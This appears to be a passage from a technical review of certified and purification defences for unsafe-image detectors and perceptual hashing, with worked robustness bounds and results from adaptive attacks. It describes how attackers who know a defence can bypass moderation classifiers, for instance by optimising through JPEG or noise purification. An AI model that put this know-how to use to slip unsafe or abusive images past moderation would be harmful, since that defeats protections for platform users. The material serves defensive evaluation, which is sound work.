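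Adversarial training gives evidence that known attacks fail, while a certified defence proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the detector's decision for a particular picture, whatever method the attacker uses.

The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee. The detector labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the majority label wins. If it labels a noisy copy "unsafe" with probability p, a perturbation δ can lower this probability at most to:

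Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The majority stays "unsafe" as long as the result is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.25 could lower the probability from 0.99 to about 0.91 at worst, so it could not change the label.

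A radius of 0.58 is small compared with the attacks above. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, it changes each by about 0.4 of a brightness level. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 12.2. More noise raises the radius, but only up to a point. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, then p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 12.2 would therefore need noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, which would destroy the picture.

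Smoothing therefore cannot certify images of this size against every perturbation within the 8/255 budget. It also requires running the detector many times per image, and the detector has to work well on noisy images.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* by Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) applies the idea to encoders, including CLIP. The smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let q be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the clean one, and let S = (1 + q)/2. For any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, the similarity between the smoothed embedding of the attacked picture and the clean embedding is then at least:

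2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

This holds if Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, S is 0.95 and the bound is about 0.79.

A similarity of 0.79 allows the embedding to turn by 38 degrees. In the earlier example, a turn of about 3 degrees was enough to bring a picture down to a concept's threshold. Ruling out such a turn requires a bound of about 0.9987, so q would have to be higher than that even for a tiny perturbation. The method is more promising for detectors that separate safe and unsafe pictures by wide angles. Xia and colleagues raise q without changing the encoder. They add a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the embedding afterwards.

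LipSim's network is designed so that its output can never move further than its input, measured by the L2 norm. This lets it certify its results against changes up to a certain L2 distance. In the retrieval test, it labelled only 26.2% of attacked unsafe pictures correctly. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the 8/255 attack could change a picture by far more than the distance covered.

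The test closest to content moderation was on perceptual hashes, the digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise copies of known pictures. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) smoothed the decision about whether two pictures match and obtained a certified L2 radius of about 0.3. Their full method also cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%, averaged over eight kinds of hash. The attackers knew the defence, so this result is more convincing than one from a standard attack.

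Part of that protection comes from slightly altering each reference picture before publication, which makes later copies harder to disguise. A platform can do this when an owner is about to publish a picture, but it doesn't work for abuse material already in circulation, because an attacker can start from an unaltered copy. Matching also can't identify new pictures, which a detector has to judge.

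### Purification

Purification cleans a picture before an unchanged detector scores it. Simple versions compress the picture or add noise. More elaborate ones use a generative model to rebuild it as a similar natural picture. The same step could protect NudeNet, LAION's detector or any other model without retraining. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), a major drawback of methods based on diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, is the amount of computation they require.

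An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the calculation and minimize s(P(x + δ)). *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured the effect of this knowledge on screenshots of web shops that AI agents had to interpret. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, but the uncertainty ranges for informed and uninformed attackers do not overlap. An attacker who plans for JPEG compression would therefore probably succeed more often than the 71.2% that Shi and colleagues measured after compression.

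Some purification results look too good. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces a picture to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. In a landmark search, its largest model scored 88.58% without an attack and 88.85% under an attack at 3/255. The higher score under attack suggests that the attack was not thorough. Rounding can also mask the gradient, so measuring how well dithering protects a model requires an adaptive attack.

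*CLIPure* (2025) cleans CLIP's embedding after the encoder has produced it. It shifts the embedding towards values more typical of natural pictures, on the grounds that about 768 well-organised numbers are easier to clean than a whole grid of pixels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses PGD as a defence by adding a small perturbation to the picture that moves its embedding away from the current, possibly manipulated, one. The paper acknowledges that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier defences of this type.

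Researchers have tested both methods mainly on general classification. For an unsafe-image detector, the cleaning step must also preserve the details that make a picture unsafe. A generative model that rebuilds pictures might smooth over or cover a small explicit area, causing the detector to miss it even without an attack. An evaluation should therefore report recall on ordinary unsafe pictures as well as robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the cleaning step.
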